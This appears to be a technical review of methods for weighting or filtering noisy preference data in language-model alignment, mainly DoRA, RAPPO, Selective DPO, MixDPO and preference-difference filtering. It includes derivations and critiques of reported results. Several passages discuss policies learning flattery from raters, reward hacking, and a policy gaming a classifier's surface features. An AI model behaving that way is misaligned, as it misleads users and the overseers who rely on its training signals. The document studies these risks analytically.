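Most of the scorers tested on swapped labels rely on the policy's own margins, so they treat whatever pattern the policy has learned from the majority as correct. A separate classifier can score the answers from their text instead. Zhu and colleagues took this approach in DoRA, a method they presented at NeurIPS 2025. DoRA trains small classifiers before training the policy and uses them to give every sample a calibration score. It then puts that score into a distributionally robust loss, which gives extra weight to samples with high losses.

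### A mixture of sources

DoRA is meant for preference data to which developers have added machine-written answers. In the main experiments, each prompt has four answers. Two are the chosen and rejected answers from the original dataset, and the other two come from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model. If p_T is the target distribution and p_i is the distribution of answers from another source i, the training answers follow the mixture

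p_mix(y|x) = α p_T(y|x) + Σ α_i p_i(y|x)

where α and the α_i are the shares of each source and sum to one. Zhu and colleagues treat the dataset's chosen answers as samples from the target distribution.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over p_mix, but the developer wants a low average loss over p_T. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each answer by p_T/p_mix, so an answer that is twice as common in the target distribution as in the mixture counts double. The weighted average loss over the mixture then equals the unweighted average loss over the target.

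A developer can compute how probable an answer is under an open model such as Mistral, but nobody knows p_T, the answer's probability under the preferences of people with the intended values. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of density ratios across the sciences, notes that when the probabilities are unknown, weighting has to use the odds given by a classifier instead.

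### From a classifier to a density ratio

For each source, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier from BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. They label the dataset's chosen answers 1 and the other answers 0. The classifier's output c estimates the probability that an answer belongs to the chosen group.

Suppose the classifier trains on N_T answers from the target and N_i from source i. A particular answer y should turn up about N_T p_T(y) times in the first group and N_i p_i(y) times in the second. An ideal classifier outputs the first group's share of these appearances:

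c = N_T p_T(y) / [N_T p_T(y) + N_i p_i(y)]

Dividing c by 1 − c cancels the denominator and leaves

p_T(y) / p_i(y) = γ · c / (1 − c), where γ = N_i / N_T

If the source and target groups are the same size and an answer is three times as common in the target as in the source, the classifier outputs 0.75 and the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If the source group is twice as large as the target group, the classifier outputs 0.60, which gives odds of 1.5. Multiplying these odds by the size ratio γ = 2 gives 3 again.

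DoRA takes this step from *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019), which used it to correct for the flaws of image generators and other generative models. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten characters from a small set of real images. Its accuracy was 66.0%, both with real images alone and with generated images added. Weighting the generated images by the classifier's ratio raised accuracy to 68.2%. DoRA attempts something close to this with machine-written answers, except that every real image was known to be real, whereas a chosen answer may be a mistake.

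Grover and colleagues also found images that looked reasonable but got low weights. They suggest that a small artifact, such as a blurry speck, may have led the classifier to identify these images as generated. They stress that real classifiers are imperfect, so the weights reduce bias but don't eliminate it.

The formula also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the answers that get an output of 0.7 should come from the target. (DoRA's calibration score is computed from these outputs, which may not be calibrated despite the name.) Errors in the output distort the ratio more as the output approaches 1. If the right output is 0.7 but an overconfident classifier gives 0.9, the estimated ratio is 9 instead of 2.3. Grover and colleagues offer several ways to reduce the effect of such errors, such as raising every weight to a power below one, which pulls the weights closer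 together.

### The calibration score

DoRA limits extreme ratios with a stabiliser of 1/n, where n is the number of answers per prompt. Without it, the term for an answer is the density ratio divided by the source's share α_i. If the classifier's two groups are the same size, this is c/[α_i(1 − c)], which has no upper limit. Adding the stabiliser to the denominator gives

c / [α_i(1 − c) + 1/n]

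The terms for a sample's answers together determine its calibration score.

If four sources each supply a quarter of the answers, the stabilised term is 4c/(2 − c). The table compares it with the unstabilised term and the exact importance weight p_T/p_mix, assuming that the target is one of the four sources and the other three are equally likely to produce the answer.

| Classifier output | Term without stabiliser | Term with stabiliser | Exact importance weight |
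|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 396 | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The stabiliser brings the terms much closer to the exact weights because it adds the target distribution to the denominator, and p_mix also includes the target. In this example, 4c/(2 − c) equals p_T/(¼p_T + ½p_i) when written with densities instead of classifier outputs. This weight can't exceed 4, because the target supplies a quarter of the data. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* describes other alignment methods that use mixture denominators for the same purpose.

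The stabiliser also reduces the error caused by overconfidence. If the classifier outputs 0.9 when 0.7 would be right, the term rises from 2.15 to 3.27, which is about 50% too high. Without the stabiliser, the term would nearly quadruple.

### The robust loss

A simple way to use the score h̃ would be to multiply each sample's loss ℓ by it. Zhu and colleagues add a second set of weights by applying the ordinary form of distributionally robust optimization to h̃ℓ, which leads to the loss

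λ log E[e^(h̃ℓ/λ)]

where E is the average over training samples and λ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the largest values of h̃ℓ. A small λ means strong concentration, while a very large λ gives the plain weighted loss.

The score therefore affects a sample's gradient twice. It multiplies the gradient directly and also appears in the exponent, so the gradient weight is proportional to

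h̃ · e^(h̃ℓ/λ)

For example, two samples could each have a loss of 2, with scores of 1.33 and 0.21, which correspond to classifier outputs of 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the setting used in the experiments, their weights are 1.33 × e^2.67 = 19.2 and 0.21 × e^0.42 = 0.32. The first weight is about 60 times the second, although the first score is only about six times the second. The ratio of the weights would be 11 to 1 at λ = 4 and 565 to 1 at λ = 0.5.

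The ratio can be even larger at the start of training. Listwise DPO, which learns from a ranking of several answers, starts at a loss of log 24, or about 3.18, when there are four. At that loss, the same two scores give weights of about 225 to 1.

These large ratios cancel much of the stabiliser's effect. The overconfident classifier above raised an answer's term from 2.15 to 3.27. If these were the scores of a sample with a loss of 2, the error would multiply its weight by 14. Even accurate scores can concentrate most of the weight on very few samples. Suppose that in a batch of 32, the size used in the experiments, 31 samples scored 1.33, one scored 3.27 and all had a loss of 2. That one sample would supply 79% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be 1.6.

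The exponent also gives more weight to samples with high losses, so a high loss can outweigh a low score. A sample with a score of 0.67 and a loss of 3 gets nearly twice the weight of one with a score of 1.33 and a loss of 0.5. ROPO and Dr. DPO instead give high-loss samples less weight, because they treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. DoRA relies on the classifier having already lowered the scores of bad samples, so that the remaining high losses come from good samples the policy hasn't learned yet.

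The paper is inconsistent about where the score belongs. The algorithm and derivation put it inside the exponential, as above, but the table comparing the method's components puts it outside, where it multiplies the logarithm of an average of e^(ℓ/λ). If this means that each sample's score multiplies its own weight, the two samples above would have weights of 6 to 1. If it means that one average score multiplies the whole loss, the score would not distinguish between samples. Anyone reproducing the method would need to decide which form to use, because the choice changes the weights by an order of magnitude.

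Zhu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the robust loss converges to its minimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The proof requires each sample's loss to be smooth and convex in the model's parameters, which is not the case for a language model. They still expect training with DoRA to behave much as it does without it, and their loss curves show stable training. But the loss can converge even if the scores favour the wrong samples.

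### Results with four answers per prompt

Zhu and colleagues trained two open base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF) and on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers. Reward models then scored the four answers to each prompt, and one of three methods trained the policy on the result:

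- Listwise DPO learns the ranking of the answers, treating it as a series of choices of the best remaining answer.
- RRHF penalises the policy for giving a worse answer a higher probability than a better one, and also trains it to imitate good answers.
- LIRE raises the average reward of the listed answers, weighted by the probabilities the policy gives them.

GPT-4o then compared the policy's answers to 400 test prompts with the datasets' chosen answers, with each pair shown in random order. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer.

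| Data and model | Listwise DPO | With DoRA | RRHF | With DoRA | LIRE | With DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Mistral | 75.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 72.8 | 84.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama | 81.0 | 82.5 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 84.5 |
| Summaries, Mistral | 53.3 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Summaries, Llama | 54.5 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 83.8 |

DoRA raises the win rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is LIRE on summaries with Mistral, where the win rate falls from 82.5 to 81.0. LIRE also has the largest gain, from 72.8 to 84.0 on HH-RLHF with Mistral. The other ten gains average about 2.4 points. With 400 prompts, a single win rate has a sampling error of 2 to 2.5 points, so only the largest gain is convincing on its own. The fact that nearly all the comparisons improved is better evidence than the size of most gains, though the comparisons are not independent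 because they share datasets, reward models and classifiers.

The third dataset, UltraFeedback, gave mixed results on two public benchmarks. The first two columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two show win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | With DoRA | Arena-Hard | With DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 18.8 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
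| RRHF | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| LIRE | 28.7 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 20.3 |

The small drop for listwise DPO may be noise. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it arose because UltraFeedback violates the assumption that chosen answers come from a single target distribution. Several models wrote those answers, so the classifier may have learned less from them. This explanation is plausible, but LIRE gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the same data.

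A preliminary experiment also compared DoRA with RSO, a method that generates new answers and selects those that resemble samples from the best policy. On HH-RLHF, DoRA's win rate was higher than RSO's with listwise DPO (58.5 against 54.0) and LIRE (57.5 against 56.0) but lower with RRHF (43.5 against 46.5). RSO was at a disadvantage because it could choose from only 8 answers per prompt, instead of the 64 in its original version.

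### Results with ordinary pairs

DoRA can also weight ordinary preference pairs, with no added answers. Zhu and colleagues report that it improved DPO and three of its variants, and infer that even widely trusted datasets contain noisy samples or answers from the wrong distribution. On HH-RLHF, they compared DoRA with two methods designed for swapped labels. The table shows win and loss rates against the dataset's chosen answers, with the reported spread of each.

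| Method | Mistral, wins | Mistral, losses | Llama, wins | Llama, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.8 ± 1.8 | 23.5 ± 1.8 | 72.9 ± 1.0 | 23.7 ± 1.7 |
| Robust DPO | 77.8 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 2.1 | 74.2 ± 1.4 | 22.9 ± 1.2 |
| Dr. DPO | 75.2 ± 1.6 | 22.4 ± 1.6 | 73.0 ± 1.4 | 24.3 ± 0.7 |
| DPO with DoRA | 75.4 ± 1.6 | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 0.9 | 20.9 ± 0.7 |

With Llama, DoRA has the most wins and the fewest losses, and its lead over DPO exceeds the spreads. With Mistral, it gains only 0.6 points over DPO, well within the spread, and Robust DPO does better on both measures. The paper's claim that DoRA has the lowest loss rate of all the methods is therefore true only for Llama.

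Robust DPO uses no scorer, yet it matches or beats the classifier on one of the two models.

### The score and the robust loss tested separately

Zhu and colleagues tested each of DoRA's two components alone: the classifier's score and the robust loss. The table shows win rates on the four-answer data. The figures for the full method match those for Mistral above.

| Data and method | Neither | Robust loss only | Score only | Both |
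|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, listwise DPO | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF, RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| HH-RLHF, LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Summaries, listwise DPO | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

The column for the score alone tests downweighting by a classifier most directly. Using the score improves three of the six results and worsens the other three, including a drop of nearly 22 points for RRHF on summaries. The robust loss alone also improves three results, by at most one point, and substantially worsens the others. Combining the score with the robust loss gives the best result in four of the six cases.

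Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a synergy between the components. This partly makes sense, since a loss that concentrates on high-loss samples can concentrate on bad ones unless something reduces their scores first. But it does not explain why the score alone damages RRHF so much on summaries, or why adding a loss that is also harmful by itself more than repairs the damage. Some of these results may reflect unstable training, since the swings are large and there is only one figure per setting.

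LIRE's results may also depend on the sign of its loss, which is the negative of an average reward. If the rewards are positive, the loss is negative, so a higher score reduces the exponential part of the weight. At a loss of −2 with λ = 1, a sample with a score of 1.33 gets a weight of 0.09, while one with a score of 0.21 gets 0.14, so the sample that the classifier rates lower has more influence. Adding a constant to every reward would change DoRA's weights, even though it would not change ordinary LIRE training.

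When Zhu and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 4 on HH-RLHF with Mistral, the policy moved closer to one trained without DoRA, and its win rate generally fell.

### What the classifier learns from the labels

The classifier learns to separate the dataset's chosen answers from the others, so it trains on the same labels whose errors DoRA should guard against. If raters usually choose well, the classifier can learn what good answers have in common and give low scores to answers that lack it. If raters share a preference for flattery, the classifier learns that preference too. Suppose flattering answers make up 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones. An ideal classifier with no other information gives flattering answers a score of 0.6 and honest ones 0.4. With two answers per prompt, the stabilised terms are 0.86 and 0.50. A pair of flattering answers therefore gets a higher score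 than a pair of honest ones, and the robust loss widens the gap.

The score may not help at all for a pair with one honest and one flattering answer. If the score treats both answers alike, it depends on which answers the pair contains, not on which one won. In the earlier example, the honest answer won 60 of 100 such comparisons. Every pair would get the same score, so plain score weighting would leave the fitted preference at 0.60.

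The score also can't identify a swapped label, because swapping the label leaves the answers unchanged. The robust loss makes the problem worse. Suppose two pairs have a score of 1, and the policy orders one correctly by a margin of 2 and the other wrongly by the same margin. The exponential gives the wrongly ordered pair 7.4 times the weight of the other, and DPO's own gradient multiplies that by another 7.4, for a total of about 55. DoRA is therefore better suited to answers from the wrong source than to wrong labels, which is consistent with its modest results against Robust DPO on ordinary pairs.

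A more accurate classifier would not necessarily help. If it fitted its training labels perfectly, its output would be near 1 for every chosen answer and near 0 for every other answer. Each sample would then have one high term and the same number of low ones, so all samples would score about the same. A classifier that gave every answer 0.5 would also score all samples the same. In both cases DoRA reduces to the robust loss alone, which cut LIRE's win rate on summaries by 12.5 points. The score is useful only if the classifier makes errors and those errors are informative about the samples.

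### Source and style as shortcuts

Different models wrote the answers in the four-answer data, so a classifier can separate the groups without learning anything about values. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of four open models had written a text. One of the four was the third version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction model, which also wrote DoRA's extra answers. A fine-tuned BERT was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

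Simple style rules don't remove these signals. A stronger classifier scored 96.3% on the same task, 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text without formatting. It was still over 90% accurate after another model rephrased the texts. Sun and colleagues found that much of the signal lies in word choice, since shuffling the words of an answer barely reduced accuracy.

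For DoRA, this means that a good answer may get a low score simply because Mistral wrote it. Importance weights should do this if the target is the distribution that produced the chosen answers. But those answers reflect their writers' habits as well as the raters' values, and the density ratio includes both. In HH-RLHF, another language model wrote the chosen answers, so its vocabulary becomes part of the target.

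*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) uses the same kind of classifier as a reward for training generative models, and warns that the classifier can separate two groups by irrelevant artifacts without giving a useful density ratio. To hide many of these artifacts, the method gives the classifier only selected features of each sample. A similar precaution for text would be to train the classifier on good and bad answers from the same model, so that it could not use authorship to predict the label.

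BERT-sized classifiers meant to measure quality also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. Three classifiers of educational value gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and about 7% of the pages that a filter would have rejected passed after the rewrite.

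In one of DoRA's examples, resembling the target made an answer worse. The prompt is a question about how to make pizza dough, and the dataset's chosen answer lists flour, salt and water but no yeast. The policy trained with LIRE alone includes yeast, while the one trained with LIRE and DoRA leaves it out but still tells the reader to let the dough rise. Zhu and colleagues present the answers with DoRA as more concise and closer to the target. The answers from the other two methods with DoRA mention yeast, so the example shows only that matching the chosen answer more closely can also copy its mistakes.

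### Why the win rates may have risen

The higher win rates do not show that DoRA brought the policy closer to the target distribution. A policy that matched that distribution exactly would produce answers as good as the dataset's chosen ones, so it should win against them about as often as it loses. Most of the trained policies already win far more often than that, and DoRA usually raises the rate further. GPT-4o must therefore favor something that the chosen answers have less of.

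Research on pretraining data found a similar pattern. Developers often train a classifier to distinguish a small trusted set of documents from ordinary web text, then keep the web pages that score highest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained models on data filtered this way. Stricter filtering generally made the models better at science questions but often made them worse at predicting the trusted documents.

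Nait Saada and colleagues explain this by the density ratio. A page ranks highly if it is likely under the trusted set and unlikely under the web text, so the filter selects pages that resemble the part of the trusted set that differs most from the web. That part suited the benchmarks best. In one test, they built a trusted set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%, while one trained on web pages selected to resemble it scored 53.8%. They conclude that the method works mainly by removing bad data, and that its scores measure something closer to similarity of style or domain than to quality.

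DoRA's weights should have a related effect. If the score were an exact importance weight, multiplying by it would turn the mixture into the target distribution. The exponential would then shift weight towards answers that differ most from the other sources and have high losses. The policy would train on an unusual part of the target, which may be better to train on than the whole. This account is untested for preference data, but it explains the results better than a closer match to the target does. It does not show whether the favoured part reflects the intended values.

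Zhu and colleagues also plotted the reward of each generated answer against the classifier's confidence that it came from the target distribution. With DoRA, higher rewards went with higher confidence more consistently, and the slope of the fitted line rose by 0.17 for Mistral and 0.13 for Llama. They take this as a sign that high-reward answers match the target better. But the same classifier supplied the training weights, so the policy had already learned most from samples that the classifier scored highly. The plot could look the same if the classifier had learned to recognise a writing style. An independent test would use human ratings or a classifier trained on different data.

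None of these experiments measures reward hacking directly. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o judged only which answer was more helpful, so the win rate does not cover the dataset's harmlessness comparisons. The win rate also can't show whether a policy won by giving better answers or by flattering the user and sounding confident. A direct test would track flattery or false claims, or check whether the training reward rose while an independent measure of quality fell.

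DoRA has some protection against classifier hacking because it computes the scores on a fixed dataset, so the policy can't raise them by writing new answers during training. Zhu and colleagues list this offline design as a limitation and propose extending the method to settings where the policy learns from its own answers. That extension would need new safeguards, because the policy could learn to imitate the surface features that raise the classifier's score.

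They state two other limitations. DoRA needs at least rough information about where each answer came from, such as whether a person or a model wrote it, and older or openly collected datasets may not record this. The robust loss is conservative, so it may help little when the data are already clean.

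## Experiments on ordinary preference data and what gets discarded

Researchers who plant errors in a dataset can check whether a method finds them. In unaltered data, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers judge a method by the model trained with it. DoRA raised most win rates in such tests by reweighting samples. Several simpler methods remove pairs, and models trained on the remaining pairs often win more comparisons than models trained on the full dataset. The removed pairs could be labelling errors, correct examples that the model can't yet learn from, or pairs on which people disagree.

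### Dropping a few pairs from each batch

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, propose a small change to DPO called RAPPO. (They are a different group from the one behind DoRA.) They observe that even a well-trained reference policy ranks some pairs against their labels, and argue that ambiguous pairs can then dominate the gradient. RAPPO handles each training batch in three steps:

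1. It compares the probabilities that the reference policy gives to the two answers. If π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) is no higher than a threshold τ, the pair counts as unaligned.
2. It ranks the unaligned pairs by their current loss.
3. It drops the q unaligned pairs with the highest loss and updates the policy on the rest.

The table shows the results of one experiment with batches of 32 pairs and τ = 1. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

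| Method | Reward score | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.55 | 6.30% |
| SimPO | 1.55 | 7.49% |
| RAPPO, 1 pair dropped | 1.66 | 2.64% |
| RAPPO, 2 pairs dropped | 1.68 | 2.60% |
| RAPPO, 4 pairs dropped | 1.68 | 2.28% |

Dropping a single pair per batch, or 3% of the data, produces most of the gain. DPO's gradient weights may explain why so few pairs matter. If 31 pairs have a margin of 2 and one has −2, that one pair supplies 19% of the total weight. Dropping eight pairs lowers the reward to 1.64, so the benefit doesn't keep growing as more pairs are dropped.

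The reward also depends on batch size. SimPO scores 1.55 with batches of 32 and 1.66 with batches of 16, a difference about as large as the gain from dropping one pair. RAPPO still helps with batches of 16, where its best score is 1.75.

Zhu and colleagues state that RAPPO's choice of pairs gives the largest expected first-order decrease in the loss, meaning the decrease the gradient predicts for a small step. They also bound its generalisation error and claim the smallest variance, though the variance inequality on their conference poster runs in the opposite direction, probably by mistake. None of these results establishes that the dropped labels are wrong.

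The first step of RAPPO may select pairs partly by length. As written, it compares the probabilities of whole answers, which shrink with every added token. If each extra token had a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer would be about a thousand times less probable. Many pairs in which the longer answer was preferred would then count as unaligned, whatever their quality. This would also explain why the threshold τ hardly matters. With four pairs dropped, the reward is 1.68 at τ = 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

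Which labels the rule keeps also depends on the starting model. If that model favours flattering answers, comparisons labelled in favour of honest answers are more likely to count as unaligned and, because their losses are high, to be removed first.

On the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO scored 0.693 for helpfulness, 34.8% higher than DPO, and 0.357 for harmlessness, 21.0% lower than DPO. Zhu and colleagues present both results as gains, which is correct only if a lower harmlessness score means safer answers. If a higher score is better, the filter made the policy more helpful but less safe.

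### Removing the hardest half

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) also raised win rates by discarding a much larger share of the data. They argue that preference pairs differ in difficulty, and that training on pairs beyond a model's capacity makes the model worse even if the labels are correct.

Gao and colleagues first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a preference pair. A pair's learned step is the earliest point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4. They measured it on 300 UltraFeedback pairs that the models had not trained on, in 40 runs covering four models and ten samples of training data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time.

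Following every pair through training takes a lot of compute, so Selective DPO uses the validation loss instead. It splits the dataset in half, trains a model on each half with DPO, and measures each model's loss on the half it has not seen. It does this for three different splits and takes the average of each pair's three losses as its difficulty. Ranking pairs by difficulty closely matches ranking them by learned step, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. The six training runs on half the data take about as much compute as three ordinary runs.

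Scoring pairs with models that haven't trained on them avoids one weakness of methods such as ROPO, whose policy may already have memorised a wrong label. But these models still learn from the same raters, so pairs that follow a preference the raters share will look easy, and exceptions to it will look hard.

Gao and colleagues compared three ways of training: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to difficult, and on only the easy pairs in random order. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla, which has cleaner labels. In the sorted training, performance fell when the model reached the difficult pairs. Training on only the easy pairs in random order did about as well as the sorted training had before that point, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

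The best share of the data to keep depends on the model. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to ten runs on Argilla for each of three sizes of the Qwen model. They estimated the best share at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A filter tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger model could use. Rankings from a 3-billion-parameter model also helped a 7-billion-parameter model slightly less than its own rankings did.

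### Whether the difficult pairs are errors

Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult pairs simply had swapped labels by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs. Performance still fell, so they concluded that label noise isn't the main cause.

The experiment does not rule out the possibility that many of the difficult pairs are mislabeled, because reversing all their labels helps only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversal would raise the error rate to 70%. Gao and colleagues ran this test on the cleaner dataset, although the difficult pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback.

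Cho and colleagues found that a reward model disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback labels. Even if all of those labels were wrong and fell in the hardest half of the data, only about 46% of that half would be wrong. Reversing every label in that half would introduce slightly more errors than it fixed, while removing the half would eliminate all the errors.

A more selective test gave similar results. When Gao and colleagues reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that a reward model judged wrong, DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 15.4% with Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% with Llama. Selective DPO, which kept the easiest half of the data, reached 27.1% and 24.9%. Either the reward model missed many swapped labels, or most of Selective DPO's benefit has another source. Mixing easy and difficult pairs in each batch did not help either, nor did changing the learning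 rate, so batch composition and learning rate also failed as simple explanations.

The experiments support the claim that DPO does badly on these pairs. They give weaker support to the explanation that the pairs are correctly labeled but exceed the model's capacity, because a larger model might also cope better with wrong labels. To tell whether capacity or wrong labels are responsible, someone would have to inspect a random sample of the hardest pairs and estimate how many are mislabeled.

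### Longer answers after removal

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers, as the earlier example with length and quality would lead us to expect. In that example, the pairs with the highest loss were those where a slightly better, shorter answer had won, so removing them doubled the learned weight on length.

The win rates fit that explanation. Adjusting for length raised DPO's score by 2.6 points with Mistral and 2.7 with Llama, but lowered the score of Selective DPO, which removes the difficult pairs, by 1.8 and 0.4 points. Selective DPO still beats DPO by 12.0 and 6.7 points after the adjustment, so length can't explain the whole gain. Its lead over WPO, the strongest competing method, is smaller, at 2.7 and 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues chose how much data to keep partly based on results on the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which may make the lead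 look larger than it would be on new prompts.

Later runs in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raise more doubt. With Llama, Selective DPO raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%, so length could account for the entire improvement in that run.

### Imitating the chosen answer instead

Pang and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models gave its two answers when the dataset was built. A smaller gap means a harder pair. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback and Argilla have a gap below 1.

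They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Groups with larger gaps produced better policies. They suggest that small gaps cause likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both answers. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the loss falls whenever the rejected answer loses more probability than the chosen one.

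The MixDPO method keeps the small-gap pairs but changes what the policy learns from them. It first applies DPO to the other pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer in each small-gap pair and ignores the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, this second step uses 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

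| Starting model and data | DPO, adjusted | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, adjusted | Selective DPO, raw | MixDPO, adjusted | MixDPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 9.4 | 16.8 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama, Argilla | 2.9 | 12.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 20.6 |

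MixDPO comes first or ties for first in every row, on both the adjusted and the raw win rate. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it scores lower than plain DPO with Llama (16.6 against 20.4), although Pang and colleagues describe its gains as consistent. They also tested an instruction-tuned version of Llama, on which Selective DPO had an adjusted win rate of only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A score that low suggests the run failed, so it is weak evidence about the method.

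The most direct comparison is between imitating the chosen answers of the small-gap pairs and discarding those pairs, after an identical DPO stage. Imitation raised the adjusted win rate notably, with little loss in the raw one. Pang and colleagues say the imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers. The benefit may therefore come from imitation in general rather than from these pairs in particular. Imitating the chosen answers of large-gap pairs would test this.

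Moving more pairs to the imitation stage sharply lowered the adjusted win rate, from 14.4% to 6.5% with about 18,700 pairs and to 3.8% with about 30,700. In the larger run, the raw win rate was 2.6%, below the 10.2% of the model before any preference training. These runs also left fewer pairs for DPO, so they don't show whether the added imitation or the smaller DPO set caused the drop.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that DPO works badly on the pairs they call difficult. They disagree about whether a different loss can learn something useful from difficult pairs, but they test this on different pairs. A pair with a large rating gap can still have a high validation loss, for example because the better answer is unusually short. A pair with a small rating gap can be easy to learn because the better answer is longer, as it is in most pairs. Pang and colleagues'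 results therefore don't show that the half of the data Selective DPO removes contains useful comparisons.

Pang and colleagues also point to earlier work in which filtering out difficult pairs hurt DPO on truthfulness tasks. Most of the benchmarks here score answers by how much a judge likes them, but a pair that adds little to that score may still teach the policy to avoid a false claim. *RMO*, by Ru, Huang and Zhang, handles close comparisons differently, mixing large and small reward margins in each batch.

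### Keeping pairs with large score gaps

Lin and colleagues filter the data for a reward model by the size of its score gap. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a first reward model on all the pairs and compute the preference difference (PD) of each:

PD = |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|

They then keep the pairs with the largest PD and train a new reward model on them. PD is an absolute value, so the direction of the gap doesn't matter. If the first reward model strongly favours the recorded loser, the pair has a high PD and stays in the data, although its high loss would make it a target for RAPPO or Selective DPO.

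Lin and colleagues base their argument for PD on the fact that most datasets contain one label per pair. If many people judged the same pair and a share p chose the better answer, its average loss would be pℓ→ + (1 − p)ℓ←. A single label for the better answer gives ℓ→ instead. The two losses differ by (1 − p)d, where d is the score gap. Lin and colleagues want the average square of this difference to be small, and conclude that p should be high and vary little between pairs.

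The derivation splits the average of a product into a product of averages, as if p and d were independent. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same score gap determines both, because p = σ(d). The difference between the two averages is then zero for a tie, reaches its maximum of 0.28 at a gap of about 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. This measure gives no reason to remove near-ties, because they contribute very little error. A better reason to remove them is that their labels are the closest to random.

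The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data and used them to train three policies by reinforcement learning. For each of 512 prompts, GPT-4 compared each policy's answer with the dataset's chosen answer. The table shows each selection method's best win rate across dataset sizes.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Highest PD | Share kept by PD |
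|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Filtering by PD beats training on all the pairs by 5 to 11 points, though part of that gain comes from reporting the best of several dataset sizes. With Mistral, even a random 60% of the data beat the full set by 4.5 points, a rough indication of how much results vary between runs. Filtering by PD raised DPO's win rate with a Llama model from 66.8% to 73.6%.

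Lin and colleagues found that performance usually dropped again when they kept less than half the data. They suggest that the reward model then learns an oversimplified preference. They also found that reward models trained on filtered data generally favoured sycophancy and other unwanted behaviour less, but the results varied considerably with the amount of data kept. These tests are useful because the other studies in this section mostly report win rates and benchmark scores.

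### Learning how much to trust each dataset
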